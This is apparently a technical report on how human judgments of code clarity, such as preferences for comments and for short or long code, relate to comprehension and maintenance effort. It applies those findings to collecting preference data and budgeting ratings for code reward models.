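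### An experiment on comments

The most detailed evidence on comments comes from Börstler and Paech (2016), in *The Role of Method Chains and Comments in Software Readability and Comprehension*. They took five Java methods of 22 to 54 lines from public projects. To make the methods as alike as possible apart from their comments and method chains, they simplified cryptic names, used the same layout throughout, kept lines under 80 characters and removed constructs irrelevant to the experiment.

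Börstler and Paech then made three versions of each method. Inside the method, one version had useful comments that explained the purpose of the code that followed, one had comments that only repeated the code, and one had no comments. In one method, for example, a loop over the "sublines" of a chess move had the useful comment "Add all available analysis data (sublines)" or the redundant comment "Add sublines". All three versions kept the comment above the method that described its general purpose. They also varied whether the code chained several method calls in one statement, which made six versions of each method and 30 in all.

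The participants were first- and second-year computer science students at Heidelberg University who took part as an almost voluntary homework exercise. Of the 255 who started, 110 finished, and the researchers removed six who had answered implausibly fast. The remaining 104 each saw all five methods in the same order, but in different versions. For each method, they

1. read the code with no time limit, then rated its readability from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy), justified the rating and summarised the code;
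2. saw the method again with two to six gaps and filled them in with suitable code, which didn't have to match the original;
3. rated the readability again.

The second step is a cloze test, a standard way to measure comprehension of ordinary text. The researchers scored each gap from 0 to 3 and divided the total by the maximum possible score. They also timed the reading and the gap-filling.

The students' ratings differed significantly between the three comment versions, with useful comments rated highest and no comments lowest. The ratings below combine the published averages for the versions with and without method chains.

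| Method | Useful comments | Redundant comments | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (22 lines) | 2.71 | 2.86 | 2.59 |
| 2 (54 lines) | 2.52 | 2.29 | 2.32 |
| 3 (46 lines) | 3.18 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| 4 (36 lines) | 2.86 | 2.97 | 2.48 |
| 5 (36 lines) | 3.25 | 2.66 | 2.84 |
| All five | 2.95 | 2.67 | 2.52 |

Comments did not change how well the students filled in the gaps. Average accuracy was between 0.43 and 0.45 in every condition. A version's rating did not correlate with its accuracy, reading time, size or complexity. Students took longer to read code with useful comments. Their median reading time, averaged over the ten groups who saw such code, was about 139 seconds, compared with about 107 in each of the other two conditions, but they must have spent some of that time reading the comments. The ratings students gave before and after the test had a correlation of 0.85, so taking it hardly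 affected their opinions.

On two of the five methods, the students gave the version with redundant comments the highest rating. Börstler and Paech conclude that the students seem to have been biased towards the existence of comments, and ask whether they considered the comments' quality at all. The overall averages suggest that they did, to some extent. Redundant comments raised the average rating by 0.15 over no comments, and useful comments raised it by another 0.28. Redundant comments therefore gave about a third of the benefit of useful ones, but this is a rough estimate because the differences are small on a five-point scale and the pattern varied from method to method.

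### The replication and other studies of comments

Sampaio and Sampaio (2024), in *Replication of a Study about the Impact of Method Chaining and Comments*, asked almost all the students in an object-oriented programming course the same questions. Their result for comments was the reverse of the original: comments made no significant difference to how readable the students found the code, but a highly significant difference to comprehension. Method chains made no difference to either, as in the original study.

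Comments thus changed only readers' opinions in the first experiment and only their comprehension in the second. The two studies can't both be a good guide to how comments affect a typical programmer. But together they show that comments can change readers' opinions of code without changing their performance on it, and the reverse, which matters for reward models.

Other experiments on comments have had mixed results. *Put The "Code" Back In "Code Comprehension Study"* (Chin and Holmes, 2026) compares the findings of 16 earlier lines of research. Experiments with 148 and 89 students found that comments helped comprehension. A partial replication of Börstler and Paech, with 277 students and developers, found that people considered comments helpful but understood the code no better. Several studies found no effect on perceived readability, and one found a negative effect. Börstler and Paech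 mention an older experiment in which comments on methods helped readers but comments on whole classes did not. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025) simulated the question-and-answer site for 91 people, who found answers more helpful when the code had block or inline comments. This is again people's opinion of the comments, and visitors to such a site want an explanation of unfamiliar code, which a project's maintainers may not need.

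Some of the disagreement may come from where comments occur in real code. Chin and Holmes analysed about 604,000 methods from 49 professionally managed projects in five languages and found that those with comments were typically longer, more complex and harder to read by the usual metrics. Programmers probably add comments where the code needs explaining. Buse and Weimer had suggested the same explanation for the modest predictive power of comments in their data, where the difficulty of the code may have offset the help from the comments.

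A study that compares commented with uncommented code from real projects will therefore tend to make comments look useless or harmful. Length causes a similar problem. Chin and Holmes found that a method's line count correlates heavily with most of the other metrics that researchers have linked to comprehension, so an apparent effect of complexity or vocabulary may be an effect of length. They assume that someone understood each method because the project's developers had reviewed it, and their data include no readers' judgments or test results, so they can show which features occur together but not which ones help.

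The same confounding can occur in preference data. If a code model comments only the difficult parts of its programs, commented programs will lose more often for reasons unrelated to the comments, and the reward model may learn that comments are bad. If the model comments most carefully when it also structures the code well, the reward model may learn that comments are good. Only comparing versions of the same code with different comments avoids both mistakes.

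### Telling a bias from a sound reason

A preference for short or commented code can be reasonable, because a short function gives its reader less to check and a good comment can supply a fact that the code doesn't contain. The preference is a bias only to the extent that raters reward shortness or comments when they don't help anyone.

To find out, a developer can make copies of the same program that differ only in the feature, including one copy in which the feature is present but useless. For the last line of Version A of the power-of-two check, the copies might be:

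```python
# No comment
return (number & (number - 1)) == 0

# With a useful comment
# A power of two has exactly one 1 in binary.
return (number & (number - 1)) == 0

# With a redundant comment
# Return whether number & (number - 1) equals 0.
return (number & (number - 1)) == 0
```

The first line of each copy is a label that raters would not see. One group of programmers chooses between the copies. Each person in a second group sees only one copy and predicts what the function returns for several numbers, while the developer records their time and accuracy. Prediction time was the best measure in Arvan's study.

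A preference for the useful comment is justified if the second group does better with it. If raters prefer the redundant comment to none and the second group does no better with it, that preference is a bias. The useful comment might also help the second group even though raters don't prefer it, as the replication by Sampaio and Sampaio suggests can happen. In that case, raters undervalue the useful comment, and a reward model trained on their choices will score it too low.

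To test for a bias towards long code, the developer can pad a copy of a program with code that does nothing for the reader, such as a variable that holds a value for one line before the function returns it, and check whether raters favour the padded copy. To test for a bias towards short code, the developer can compress a program by merging statements or shortening names. If raters like the compressed version but predict its output more slowly than the original's, they are rewarding brevity over clarity.

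Börstler and Paech's data suggest a bias under this test, because redundant comments raised the ratings slightly but didn't raise accuracy. However, the accuracy measure could have missed a real benefit, because Börstler and Paech placed most of the gaps where the method chains were, not where the comments gave information. Students also had unlimited time, which they acknowledge makes comprehension hard to measure, since readers can make up for unclear code by studying it longer. A developer who runs such a test should ask about the facts that the comments explain and analyse time as well as accuracy.

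### Changing what raters see

Developers can avoid part of the problem before collecting any judgments, by controlling the differences between the two programs in a pair.

The easiest measure is to run both versions through a formatter, a program that rewrites code in a standard layout. This removes differences in indentation, brace placement and line length. In the Java survey, votes on such differences were as lopsided as 48 to 10. Most projects can automatically format whatever the code model writes, so a reward for layout would teach the model to do what a free tool already does. Formatters usually keep the author's blank lines between statements, however, so the developer may need to remove or standardise those separately.

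Matching pairs on length takes more work, because the developer has to sample many programs for each prompt and pair those of similar length, for example within 10% of each other. Tokens, excluding comments, are a better measure of length than lines, because layout changes the line count but not the token count. Matching removes length as an explanation for the rater's choice, but it also removes the pairs that would teach the reward model that 20 unnecessary lines make a program worse. Matched pairs could make up most of the data, with a smaller set of unmatched pairs to teach the model that lesson.

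For comments, the developer can show the same pair twice, once as written and once with the comments removed, to different raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer Version A of the power-of-two check when it has a comment and Version B has none, but only 35% prefer Version A after the developer removes the comment. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a preference share s corresponds to a gap between the scores of

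```
gap = log( s / (1 − s) )
```

Version A leads by 0.41 points with the comment and trails by 0.62 without it, so the comment improves A's relative rating by about 1.02 points. The developer can check whether redundant comments have a similar effect. If they do, labels from the pairs with comments removed are safer for training. If only useful comments do, removing comments would discard real information about clarity. Showing every pair with and without comments doubles the number of judgments, but a sample of a few hundred pairs may be enough to estimate the typical effect.

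Raters can also answer a separate question about the comments, such as "Do the comments add any information that isn't in the code?" The developer can then weight or ignore the comment score. HelpSteer's raters similarly scored verbosity separately from helpfulness. This works only if raters can keep the two judgments separate, and a rater who likes the comments may also rate the code more generously. Hiding the comments until raters have judged the code should reduce that influence.

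### A length term in the Bradley–Terry model

When a developer already has unmatched data, a statistical correction is the remaining option. The developer adds the difference in length to the gap between the two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula:

```
P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^-((a − b) + β × (length of A − length of B)))
```

The coefficient β measures how much raters favour longer programs for their length alone, and it is negative if they favour shorter ones. After training, the developer drops the length term and uses only the scores a and b as rewards.

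The same votes can imply a small or a large difference in score, depending on β. Suppose 69% of raters prefer program A, which is 20 tokens longer than program B. A 69% preference corresponds to a total gap of 0.8 in the formula. If length is measured in tens of tokens and β is 0.3, length accounts for 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 of that gap, and the scores differ by only 0.2. At equal length, the formula predicts that 55% of raters would prefer A. If β is −0.3, raters chose A despite its length, so the scores must differ by 1.4, and 80% of raters would prefer A at equal length.

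The difficulty lies in estimating β. Suppose that in every pair the longer program is also the clearer one, and that the difference in clarity is always proportional to the difference in length. If each ten tokens bring c points of clarity, the gap in the formula becomes

```
gap = (c + β) × difference in length
```

The votes determine only the sum c + β. In the example, a gap of 0.8 for 20 tokens means the sum is 0.4. Raters might care only about clarity (c = 0.4, β = 0) or mostly about length (c = 0.1, β = 0.3). They might also dislike length but value the clarity that comes with it (c = 0.6, β = −0.2). All three predict the same votes, so more data of this kind cannot separate them. The developer needs pairs in which the longer program is sometimes less clear.

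Even with varied data, a reward model's score can reflect length directly, because the model reads the whole program. If it raises the scores of long programs and β falls to compensate, the predictions stay the same, so training may divide the effect of length more or less arbitrarily between the score and the correction. The formula is safer when each score belongs to something that produces programs of many lengths, such as one code model compared with another, because the score is then the same for all of that model's programs.

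When training a reward model, the developer can instead measure β separately, using the padded copies described earlier, and hold it fixed. The copies suit this because both contain the same useful code. Suppose raters prefer the copy with 20 extra tokens in 57% of cases. The gap is then log(0.57 / 0.43), or 0.28, and β is 0.14 per ten tokens. In the example above, length would account for 0.28 of the 0.8. The scores would then differ by 0.52, which predicts that raters would prefer A 63% of the time at equal length. This β applies only to the kind of padding the developer tested. Extra comments, blank lines and unnecessary variables may each have a different effect, so each may need its own term.

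The correction can also remove too much. If shorter programs really are easier to understand and the developer treats the whole preference for them as bias, the reward model will stop penalising needless code. The measured β should cover only the part of the preference that, judging by the copies, clarity doesn't justify.

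## Judgments made while reading compared with difficulty while modifying

Redundant comments raised students' ratings without helping them fill in the missing code. Judgments made while reading may likewise fail to reflect how hard the code is to modify later. Researchers have often compared such judgments with tests of understanding, but rarely with the effort of changing the code, which matters more to a maintainer.

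### Claimed and tested understanding

Scalabrino and colleagues checked developers' claims of understanding with three questions. They used 50 Java methods of 30 to 70 lines from ten popular projects. Most of the 63 participants were bachelor's students and 13 were professionals, and each worked through up to eight methods. To imitate normal work, the researchers let participants open the other code that a method used and search the web. The study's website hid the method before asking the questions, which covered what a name in the code meant, what a call to another part of the project did, and why the method used an outside library.

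Participants claimed to understand the method in about 69% of the 444 evaluations. In about 20% of all evaluations, they claimed to understand it but then answered at most one question correctly. By this test, about three in ten claims of understanding were wrong (0.20 / 0.69 = 0.29).

That figure probably overstates the problem. Because the method was hidden, some people may have understood it but forgotten a detail, and a reader can follow a method without knowing what an abbreviation stands for. The experiment also couldn't identify people who understood a method but said they didn't, because anyone who said that got no questions and a score of zero.

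The researchers also interviewed five experienced developers about four of the methods. Four of the five gave up on the lowest-scoring method after about five minutes. Two of the five nevertheless called it understandable, though one of those two admitted that he had only roughly understood it. Three developers said they had understood another method, but when the researchers asked for a precise description, one realised that he couldn't explain why it contained a loop. Asking raters to describe the code before they judge it may therefore catch some false impressions of understanding.

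The interviews also show that code that is easier to understand can be harder to change. One developer said that repetition made the easiest method hard to maintain, but he didn't think it made the method harder to understand. Another said that the method's abstract return type, which covers several concrete kinds of result, made the code easier to extend but harder to follow. A rater who prefers whichever version is quicker to understand would not choose the design that this developer considered easier to extend.

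Claims of understanding and correct answers also correlated with different features of the code. Claims correlated most strongly with the length of the longest line (a Kendall's tau of −0.13), so people were slightly less likely to claim they understood code with long lines. Correct answers had one of their strongest correlations with the number of parameters a method takes (also −0.13). These correlations are very weak, and some may be accidental. When Scalabrino and colleagues first ran the study in 2017, with 46 participants and 324 evaluations, ten metrics correlated slightly with reading time. After they added 17 participants, only one still did.

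### One metric against time, opinion and correct answers

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner compared time, opinion and correct answers across many experiments by checking each against the same metric, Cognitive Complexity. SonarSource, a company that makes code analysis tools, designed the metric to measure understandability. It adds a point for each loop, condition, sequence of logical operators or other break in a program's straight-line flow, and extra points when such structures are nested.

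The metric gives two of the three versions of the power-of-two check the same score. Version A has one condition and Version C has one logical operator, so each scores 1. Version B has a condition and a loop, so it scores 2 and ranks as the least clear. The metric doesn't penalize the binary trick in Version A, because the trick requires knowledge rather than extra control flow.

*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020) combined ten earlier datasets, which together contained 427 snippets and about 24,000 human evaluations. For each dataset, the study averaged people's results on each snippet and correlated the averages with cognitive complexity. It then pooled the correlations.

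| What people provided | Datasets | Snippets | Pooled correlation | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Opinion (higher means easier) | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |

People spent longer on complex code and rated it somewhat harder, but answered questions about it almost as well. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers compensate for the difficulty by taking more time. If so, counting only correct answers will miss much of the difficulty, and asking for an opinion after a few seconds may miss it too.

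The figures 0.54 and −0.29 come from different collections of code, so the difference between them may not show that opinions measure difficulty less well than time does. Almost half of the rated snippets are Buse and Weimer's short fragments, for which nobody recorded times. These fragments have a median complexity of only 1, which leaves the metric little variation to explain.

Nor do the two correlations reveal how closely opinion and time agree with each other. If a metric correlates at x with time and at y with opinions of difficulty on the same snippets, the correlation between time and opinion can lie anywhere in this range:

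```
x × y ± √((1 − x²) × (1 − y²))
```

With x = 0.54 and y = 0.29 (positive here because higher now means harder), the range runs from −0.65 to 0.96. Opinions could therefore match reading time almost perfectly or be negatively correlated with it. Studies need to collect both opinions and reading times from people reading the same code, as Arvan and colleagues did.

### Four systems built to one specification

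The most direct comparison between expert opinion and later maintenance began when Simula Research Laboratory in Norway needed a web system to keep track of its own studies. It hired four consultancy companies to build the system independently from the same specification, at prices from €18,020 to €61,070. As in a good preference pair, the four resulting Java programs, Systems A to D, did nearly the same job but were written differently. They had similar overall architectures but very different designs, with 24 classes in System C and 162 in System B.

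Two engineers, one with ten years of experience and one with more than twenty, reviewed the systems for maintainability. The researcher Bente Anda published their rankings in 2007. Both engineers put System A first and System D second. One cared more about size and simplicity and put the large System B last. The other cared more about the principles of object-oriented design and put System C last, because its code was messy.

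Simula later moved its website to a new platform, where none of the systems could run, and paid two companies in Eastern Europe €50,000 to update them. *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability* (Yamashita and Counsell, 2012) compared this work with the engineers' opinions. The researchers picked six developers from a pool of 65, largely for their scores on a programming test. Each developer worked alone on the same three tasks, which were to connect a system to the new platform's data, replace its login and add a report that users could configure. The researchers recorded the hours each developer spent and the defects each introduced, giving some defects more weight.

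Each developer then repeated the tasks on a second system. The first round took about twice as long on average, because by the second the developers knew the tasks and could reuse code. Yamashita and Counsell therefore used only the first round, which leaves six projects. The table also includes the number of code smells in each system, as counted by two commercial tools. Code smells are patterns that suggest a design problem, such as an overlong method or duplicated code.

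| System | Lines, including comments and blanks | Code smells | Rank by expert 1 | Rank by expert 2 | Hours per project | Mean hours | Mean defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,205 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 57 and 110 | 84 | 15 |
| B | 26,662 | 161 | 4 | 3 | 131 | 131 | 21 |
| C | 5,768 | 44 | 3 | 4 | 64 and 54 | 59 | 9.5 |
| D | 9,942 | 97 | 2 | 2 | 63 | 63 | 10 |

The four systems form six preference pairs. Expert 1's preferences matched the maintenance hours on three pairs and expert 2's on two, while random guessing would match three on average. Always preferring the system with fewer lines would match five, and always preferring the one with fewer code smells would match all six. Ranking the systems by defects gives the same order as ranking them by maintenance hours.

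Six projects are too few to give much confidence in these scores, and one slow project affects them a lot. If only the faster of the two developers had worked on System A, the order by hours would have been A, C, D, B. One expert would then have been right on five pairs and the other on four. The faster developer seems to have sacrificed quality for speed, with a defect score of 18 against the slower developer's 12, so the order by defects would still have been C, D, A, B. Systems C and D are too close to separate, because their mean hours differ by four, while the two developers who worked on C differed by ten.

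Yamashita and Counsell nevertheless call expert judgment the most accurate and flexible of the methods they compared. They don't dispute that counting smells matched the outcome better, but they object that most smells correlated with class size, so the count may measure no more than the number of lines. Smells per line should correct for size, but that measure made the huge System B look best. The experts, in contrast, considered how the systems would be used. They wrote that A was probably the most maintainable as long as the extensions were not too large, and that D might be a good choice for a large extension. For C, they expected small tasks to be easy and a significant extension to be unrealistic. This forecast was reasonable, because the actual tasks were small to medium.

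This defends the experts' written review better than it defends their rankings. A preference label keeps only the ranking, so a reward model would never receive the condition that made the forecast about C useful.

Yamashita and Counsell sorted the systems into high, medium and low maintainability and reported a kappa of 0.50 for the experts and 0.75 for the smell count, but these numbers equal the uncorrected share of systems placed in the right group (two of four and three of four). Corrected for chance, the kappas are about 0.20 and 0.64.

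Although the experts ranked A highest, the developers said in interviews after the work that it was quick to start on but easy to break, partly because of duplicated code and because classes meant only for data access did other jobs too. They called D understandable and balanced. One developer considered C maintainable only because it was small, and another complained of bugs in its one big class. These opinions fit the hours and defects better than the experts' rankings do, but the developers had just experienced the difficulties. Their opinions also cannot be scored on the six pairs, because the researchers summarised interviews instead of asking for a ranking.

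### Maintainers forecasting their own difficulties

Other evidence comes from maintainers who predicted how their next task would go. In *The prediction ability of experienced software maintainers*, Jørgensen, Sjøberg and Kirkebøen (2000) followed 109 randomly selected tasks in a large Norwegian organisation. Once maintainers had understood a task's specification, the researchers asked whether they knew how to solve it, and treated high confidence as a prediction of no major difficulties. Immediately after the task, the researchers asked whether any major unexpected difficulties had come up. Experienced maintainers' predictions were no more reliable than those of inexperienced ones, except on small, simple corrections.

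In a second analysis, Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2002, *Impact of Experience on Maintenance Skills*) kept only the first task from each of the 54 maintainers, so that no maintainer was counted more than once.

| Before the task | Major unexpected problems | No major unexpected problems |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10 | 23 |
| Not confident | 8 | 13 |

Confident maintainers had major problems in 30% of their tasks and the others in 38%, so confidence was a weak predictor of them. The forecasts were right for 31 of the 54 tasks, while forecasting "no problems" every time would have been right for 36. The chance-corrected agreement between forecast and outcome is about 0.08.

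A rule that predicted problems for any change of 75 lines or more was right for 35 tasks. Jørgensen and Sjøberg point out that the rule had an unfair advantage because it used the actual size of the change, which the maintainers could only guess beforehand. They also tested the rule on the same data they had used to choose it.

Maintainers who knew the application better ran into fewer major unexpected problems. Those who had such problems had worked on it for a median of 1.25 years, against 3 years for the rest, but longer experience did not make maintainers' forecasts more accurate. Jørgensen and Sjøberg attribute this to poor feedback, since maintainers found out whether a task had gone badly but not which of its features they should have taken as warning signs, and nobody kept a record of earlier forecasts. Someone who labels preference pairs gets even less feedback, because they never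 learn what happened when a programmer changed the code.

This study is indirect evidence about clarity. The researchers asked about a task rather than the code, and some of the unexpected problems came from changed requirements or poor communication with customers, which reading the code could not have revealed. Making a yes-or-no forecast about one task may also be harder than comparing two programs. The result gives reason to doubt programmers' unaided sense of future difficulty, but it doesn't show that they choose the wrong version when they see two.

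### Code written with AI help, changed by someone else

An experiment on code written with AI help used a design closer to what developers of reward models need. For *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI help. The researchers compared how long the second group took, the test coverage of the final code and its score on CodeHealth, a metric that deducts points for code smells.

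An experiment in late 2024 found no significant difference in completion time or quality between modifying inherited code written with AI help and modifying inherited code written without it. Any advantage for the code written with AI help was at most small and very uncertain. The experiment took place before agents that write code on their own became common, so it doesn't settle how easily people can change such agents' code. Completion time was also a rough measure, because many participants took breaks and the researchers largely replaced the recorded times with participants' own estimates.

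The experiment can't show whether opinions about clarity predict later effort, because it didn't collect any. After the task, participants said whether they had enjoyed it, made fast progress on an unfamiliar system and written good code. Asking them how easy the inherited code had been to change would have supplied about 75 judgments to compare with completion times and quality scores. Having other programmers rate the same code without changing it would have shown how much modifying the code added to their judgments.

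Borg and colleagues do point to indirect evidence that expert opinion matters. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that CodeHealth predicts maintenance costs and defects, and that it matches the expert ratings collected by Schnappinger and colleagues better than competing metrics do. Borg works for CodeScene, the company behind CodeHealth. Even if CodeHealth correlates with both expert opinions and costs, those opinions may not correlate with costs, for the reason given by the formula above.

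### Why the two can differ

Much of the work of changing code is finding the places to edit and working out what else the edits will break, which a rater reading a snippet doesn't do. The developer who worked on System B had trouble finding those places because the logic was spread over many classes, though each class might look clear on its own. Some edits had so many side effects that the developer had to undo them and try another approach. System B also had 9,135 comments, while the other systems had between 1,412 and 2,508, so a rater who rewards commented code would probably have scored it highly.

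System C's developers, by contrast, disliked its big central class, which had caused bugs and delays, but the whole system was small enough to learn quickly. A rater looking at part of that class would see the mess but not the benefit of the system's small size.

Which version is easier to modify also depends on the change. If programmers need the power-of-two check to handle powers of three, Version B is easier to modify. If they only need it to raise an error for negative numbers, they edit the same opening lines in both versions, and the trick in Version A hardly matters. Raters who aren't given a task have to imagine one, and they may not all imagine the same one.

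Knowledge of the surrounding code also complicates the comparison. Yamashita and Counsell cite research in which developers who knew a module less well reported more smells in it than developers who knew it well. In related research, evaluators agreed most about simple smells but little about whether to restructure the code. Raters may therefore agree more about visible flaws than about maintenance decisions.

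The local text still matters. Jørgensen and Sjøberg describe a study from the 1980s in which experienced programmers changed programs more efficiently than novices, but only if the programs followed normal conventions. They lost this advantage when functions and variables had names that didn't fit what they did. Raters can judge naming from a short snippet. Reading judgments therefore probably capture part of what makes code easy to change, but they miss much of the effect of structure and size.

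### Asking for the judgment after a change

A developer can bring the judgment closer to maintenance by having raters modify both programs before choosing between them. Existing studies contain most of the parts of such a design, though none of those described here combines them:

1. The developer samples two programs for the same task from the code model, confirms that both pass the tests, and places each in a copy of the same project.
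2. Someone who hasn't seen either program writes a change request, along with tests for the new behaviour. Requests that resemble changes in real projects are best.
3. A rater makes the change in one program and then in the other. Half of the raters start with each program.
4. The rater chooses the program they would rather change again, indicates how strong the preference is and names anything that surprised them.
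5. The developer records the time, the failed tests and the choice, and trains the reward model on the choices.

Alternating the order matters because of what happened in the Simula project, where the second system took half as long. Suppose that a change takes a newcomer 30 minutes in program A and 20 in program B, and that any second attempt takes half the usual time. Raters who start with A need 30 minutes for A and 10 for B, so A seems to take three times as long. Raters who start with B need 20 minutes for B and 15 for A, so A seems quicker, with a ratio of 0.75. The geometric mean of the two ratios recovers the true one:

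```
√(3 × 0.75) = 1.5 = 30 / 20
```

The calculation also cancels out each rater's general speed, because the same person works on both programs. It assumes that the first attempt helps with the second equally, whichever program comes first. If raters learn more from the clearer program, the estimate will be somewhat wrong. Using a different request of similar difficulty for the second program would reduce the learning, but then the order of the requests would also have to alternate between raters. Alternating the order of the programs also reduces bias in the raters' choices, since they might otherwise favour whichever program they changed second, when they already knew what to do.

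Using the choices as labels may seem odd when the developer also has the times, but individual times are very noisy. The two developers on System A took 57 and 110 hours for the same work. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed per program to detect a difference in average time when different people work on each program:

```
people per program = 16 × (variation between people / difference to detect)²
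```

If the standard deviation of the times for a change is 40% of the average, detecting a 20% difference takes 16 × (0.4 / 0.2)² = 64 people per program. Having each person work on both programs reduces the number, but probably not to the one to five raters who usually judge each pair in preference data. When raters choose between the programs, they can allow for ten minutes lost to an interruption or to their own typing mistake. Times and failed tests are more useful for checking, across hundreds of pairs, whether the programs that raters prefer after a change are also quicker and safer to change.

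The design can also show how much modifying the code changes people's minds, if some raters give a first opinion after only reading it. Other raters should skip that step, because people may stick to an answer they have already given. Börstler and Paech's students hardly changed their ratings after filling in the gaps, perhaps because the exercise taught them little about the code's clarity, or because they stayed close to the first rating they remembered. Comparing raters who gave an early opinion with raters who did not would separate these explanations.

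A developer who wants a general label needs more than one change request for each pair. If the only request were to handle powers of three, raters would prefer Version B's loop, and the reward model could learn that loops are better than compact expressions. Giving two or three kinds of request to different raters would show whether the preference depends on the task. If it does, the developer can treat the pair as close to a tie, or give the reward model the kind of change along with the code.

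The developer must also decide whether raters may use an AI assistant. Borg and colleagues banned assistants in their second phase, which suits a reward meant to help people who edit code by hand. A rater with an assistant might barely read either program and prefer the one the assistant handled better. That preference is legitimate if future maintainers will also use assistants, but it doesn't measure how clear the code is to a person.

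Labels made after modifying code take far more of a programmer's time than reading judgments, so a developer will probably collect them for only a sample of pairs and use the sample to interpret the reading labels. If the two kinds of label agree on 75 of 100 sampled pairs, the developer can turn the remaining reading labels into soft labels with a target of 0.75. The 95% interval for the agreement rate would run from about 66% to 83%, which is precise enough to distinguish useful labels from guesses.

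Labels given while reading might match later choices well when the two programs differ mainly in their names, and poorly when one spreads its logic over more functions. Measuring the match rate separately for each kind of pair would show where these labels are good enough, but each rate would need its own sample of about 100 pairs to be equally precise.

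## What the judgments cost and how to spend a budget

Judgments made by reading alone are already expensive, because qualified programmers have to spend time on every pair. The main cost is

```
cost per usable pair = (raters per pair × hours per judgment × hourly pay) / share of pairs kept
```

A developer pays for every judgment, including those on pairs that turn out to be too contested to use, so the cost per usable pair depends on the share of pairs kept. Screening raters adds a cost for each person hired.

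### Minutes per judgment

Published times for comparing two programs vary widely. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), developers took 7.8 minutes on average to judge which of two programs was more correct, efficient or secure, and about 1% of judgments took longer than 26 minutes. In a pilot for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), people gave numeric preferences on about 90 pairs of programs an hour, or one every 40 seconds.

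The questions raters were asked probably explain much of the difference. They may have to test a program by hand to check that it is correct, but they can state a preference without proving anything. In 40 seconds, a rater has little time to work out what either program does, so the judgment may rest mostly on what they notice first, such as length and comments.

Nobody seems to have published how long it takes to compare code on clarity alone. The students in Börstler and Paech's study took about 107 seconds to read an uncommented method, and the methods averaged 39 lines. Reading two such methods would take about 3.6 minutes, so five minutes per judgment is a reasonable assumption for code of that size.

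Raters need much longer if they have to understand the surrounding project. For *ContextBench* (2026), experts marked the code that a programmer would need to resolve an issue in a real project. This took about 40 minutes per issue on average, and up to 90 minutes for the hardest. A rater who judges whether a patch fits its project would have to find much of the same code.

Checking an existing score is far quicker. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025), one expert checked 1,962 programs in 14 hours, about 25 seconds each, and left the preset score unchanged for 73% of them. The researchers concluded that the preset scores were accurate, and raters agreed almost perfectly on a 10% sample (a kappa of 0.967). But anchoring could also explain the unchanged scores, and the agreement can't rule that out if all the raters started from the same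 preset scores.

Asking raters for reasons adds less time when they have already read carefully. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long answers took 419 seconds, and choosing and also marking passages in them took 455, or 9% more. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a judgment in a chat task took under a minute, and explaining it aloud afterwards took about five minutes more. Raters in the code preference pilot judged 6 pairs an hour when they had to give reasons, compared with 90 when they didn't. Explaining a quick judgment probably takes longer because the rater has to do the thinking they skipped.

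### Pay for programmers

Reliable figures for what programmers earn from this work are scarce. People with work experience in software engineering judged the 8,857 code samples in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Scale AI, which recruited them, sets pay by project, required skills and local cost of living, but the paper does not report the amount. A single figure would also hide differences between countries, since about 25% of the code raters were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

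Academic studies pay modestly. The code preference study paid €14 an hour for its main task and €28 an hour for a 15-minute qualification test. Arvan and colleagues gave each of their senior engineers a $50 gift card for three rounds of ranking, so they were nearly volunteers.

Advertised rates are much higher. Mercor's *Senior Software Engineer* (2026), a job advert from a company that recruits specialists for AI laboratories, offered $60 to $100 an hour in April for evaluating AI answers to programming questions on qualities that included clarity. Mercor's *Software Engineering Expert*, an undated listing, gives a range of $70 to $150 an hour for the company's software engineering work. Companies have reason to advertise their best rates to attract applicants, so actual pay may be lower. The only news report with a figure, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies,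 Documents Show*, covers other experts. It says at least 300 people received $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions, which took about two hours each.

### A worked budget

Suppose a developer wants three raters to judge each of 1,000 pairs, each judgment takes five minutes, and raters earn $60 an hour. The work would take 250 hours and cost $15,000, or $15 a pair. The five minutes is an estimate from students' reading times, and $60 is the bottom of an advertised range.

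| Scenario for 1,000 pairs | Raters per pair | Minutes per judgment | Hours | Cost at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 3 | 5 | 250 | $15,000 |
| Quick preferences | 3 | 0.67 | 33 | $2,000 |
| Comparisons as slow as Liu's | 3 | 7.8 | 390 | $23,400 |
| Programs of about 200 lines | 3 | 20 | 1,000 | $60,000 |
| Judgments that require the project | 3 | 40 | 2,000 | $120,000 |
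| One rater's reliability is 0.26 | 12 | 5 | 1,000 | $60,000 |
| One rater's reliability is 0.14 | 25 | 5 | 2,083 | $125,000 |

The last two rows use the number of raters needed for a combined reliability of 0.8. The 20 minutes for longer programs is based on the assumption that reading time grows in proportion to length. The increases multiply, so 200-line programs with 12 raters each would cost $240,000.

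Discarded pairs raise the price further. When Liu and colleagues asked three developers which of two programs they would use, the answers were free of conflict for only 145 of 309 pairs. Keeping the same share would raise the price from $15 to $32 per usable pair. Wang and colleagues kept about 70% of their pairs, and at that rate the price would be $21. Their filtering raised weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, from 0.489 to 0.878, but part of that rise is automatic because the filter removes disagreement.

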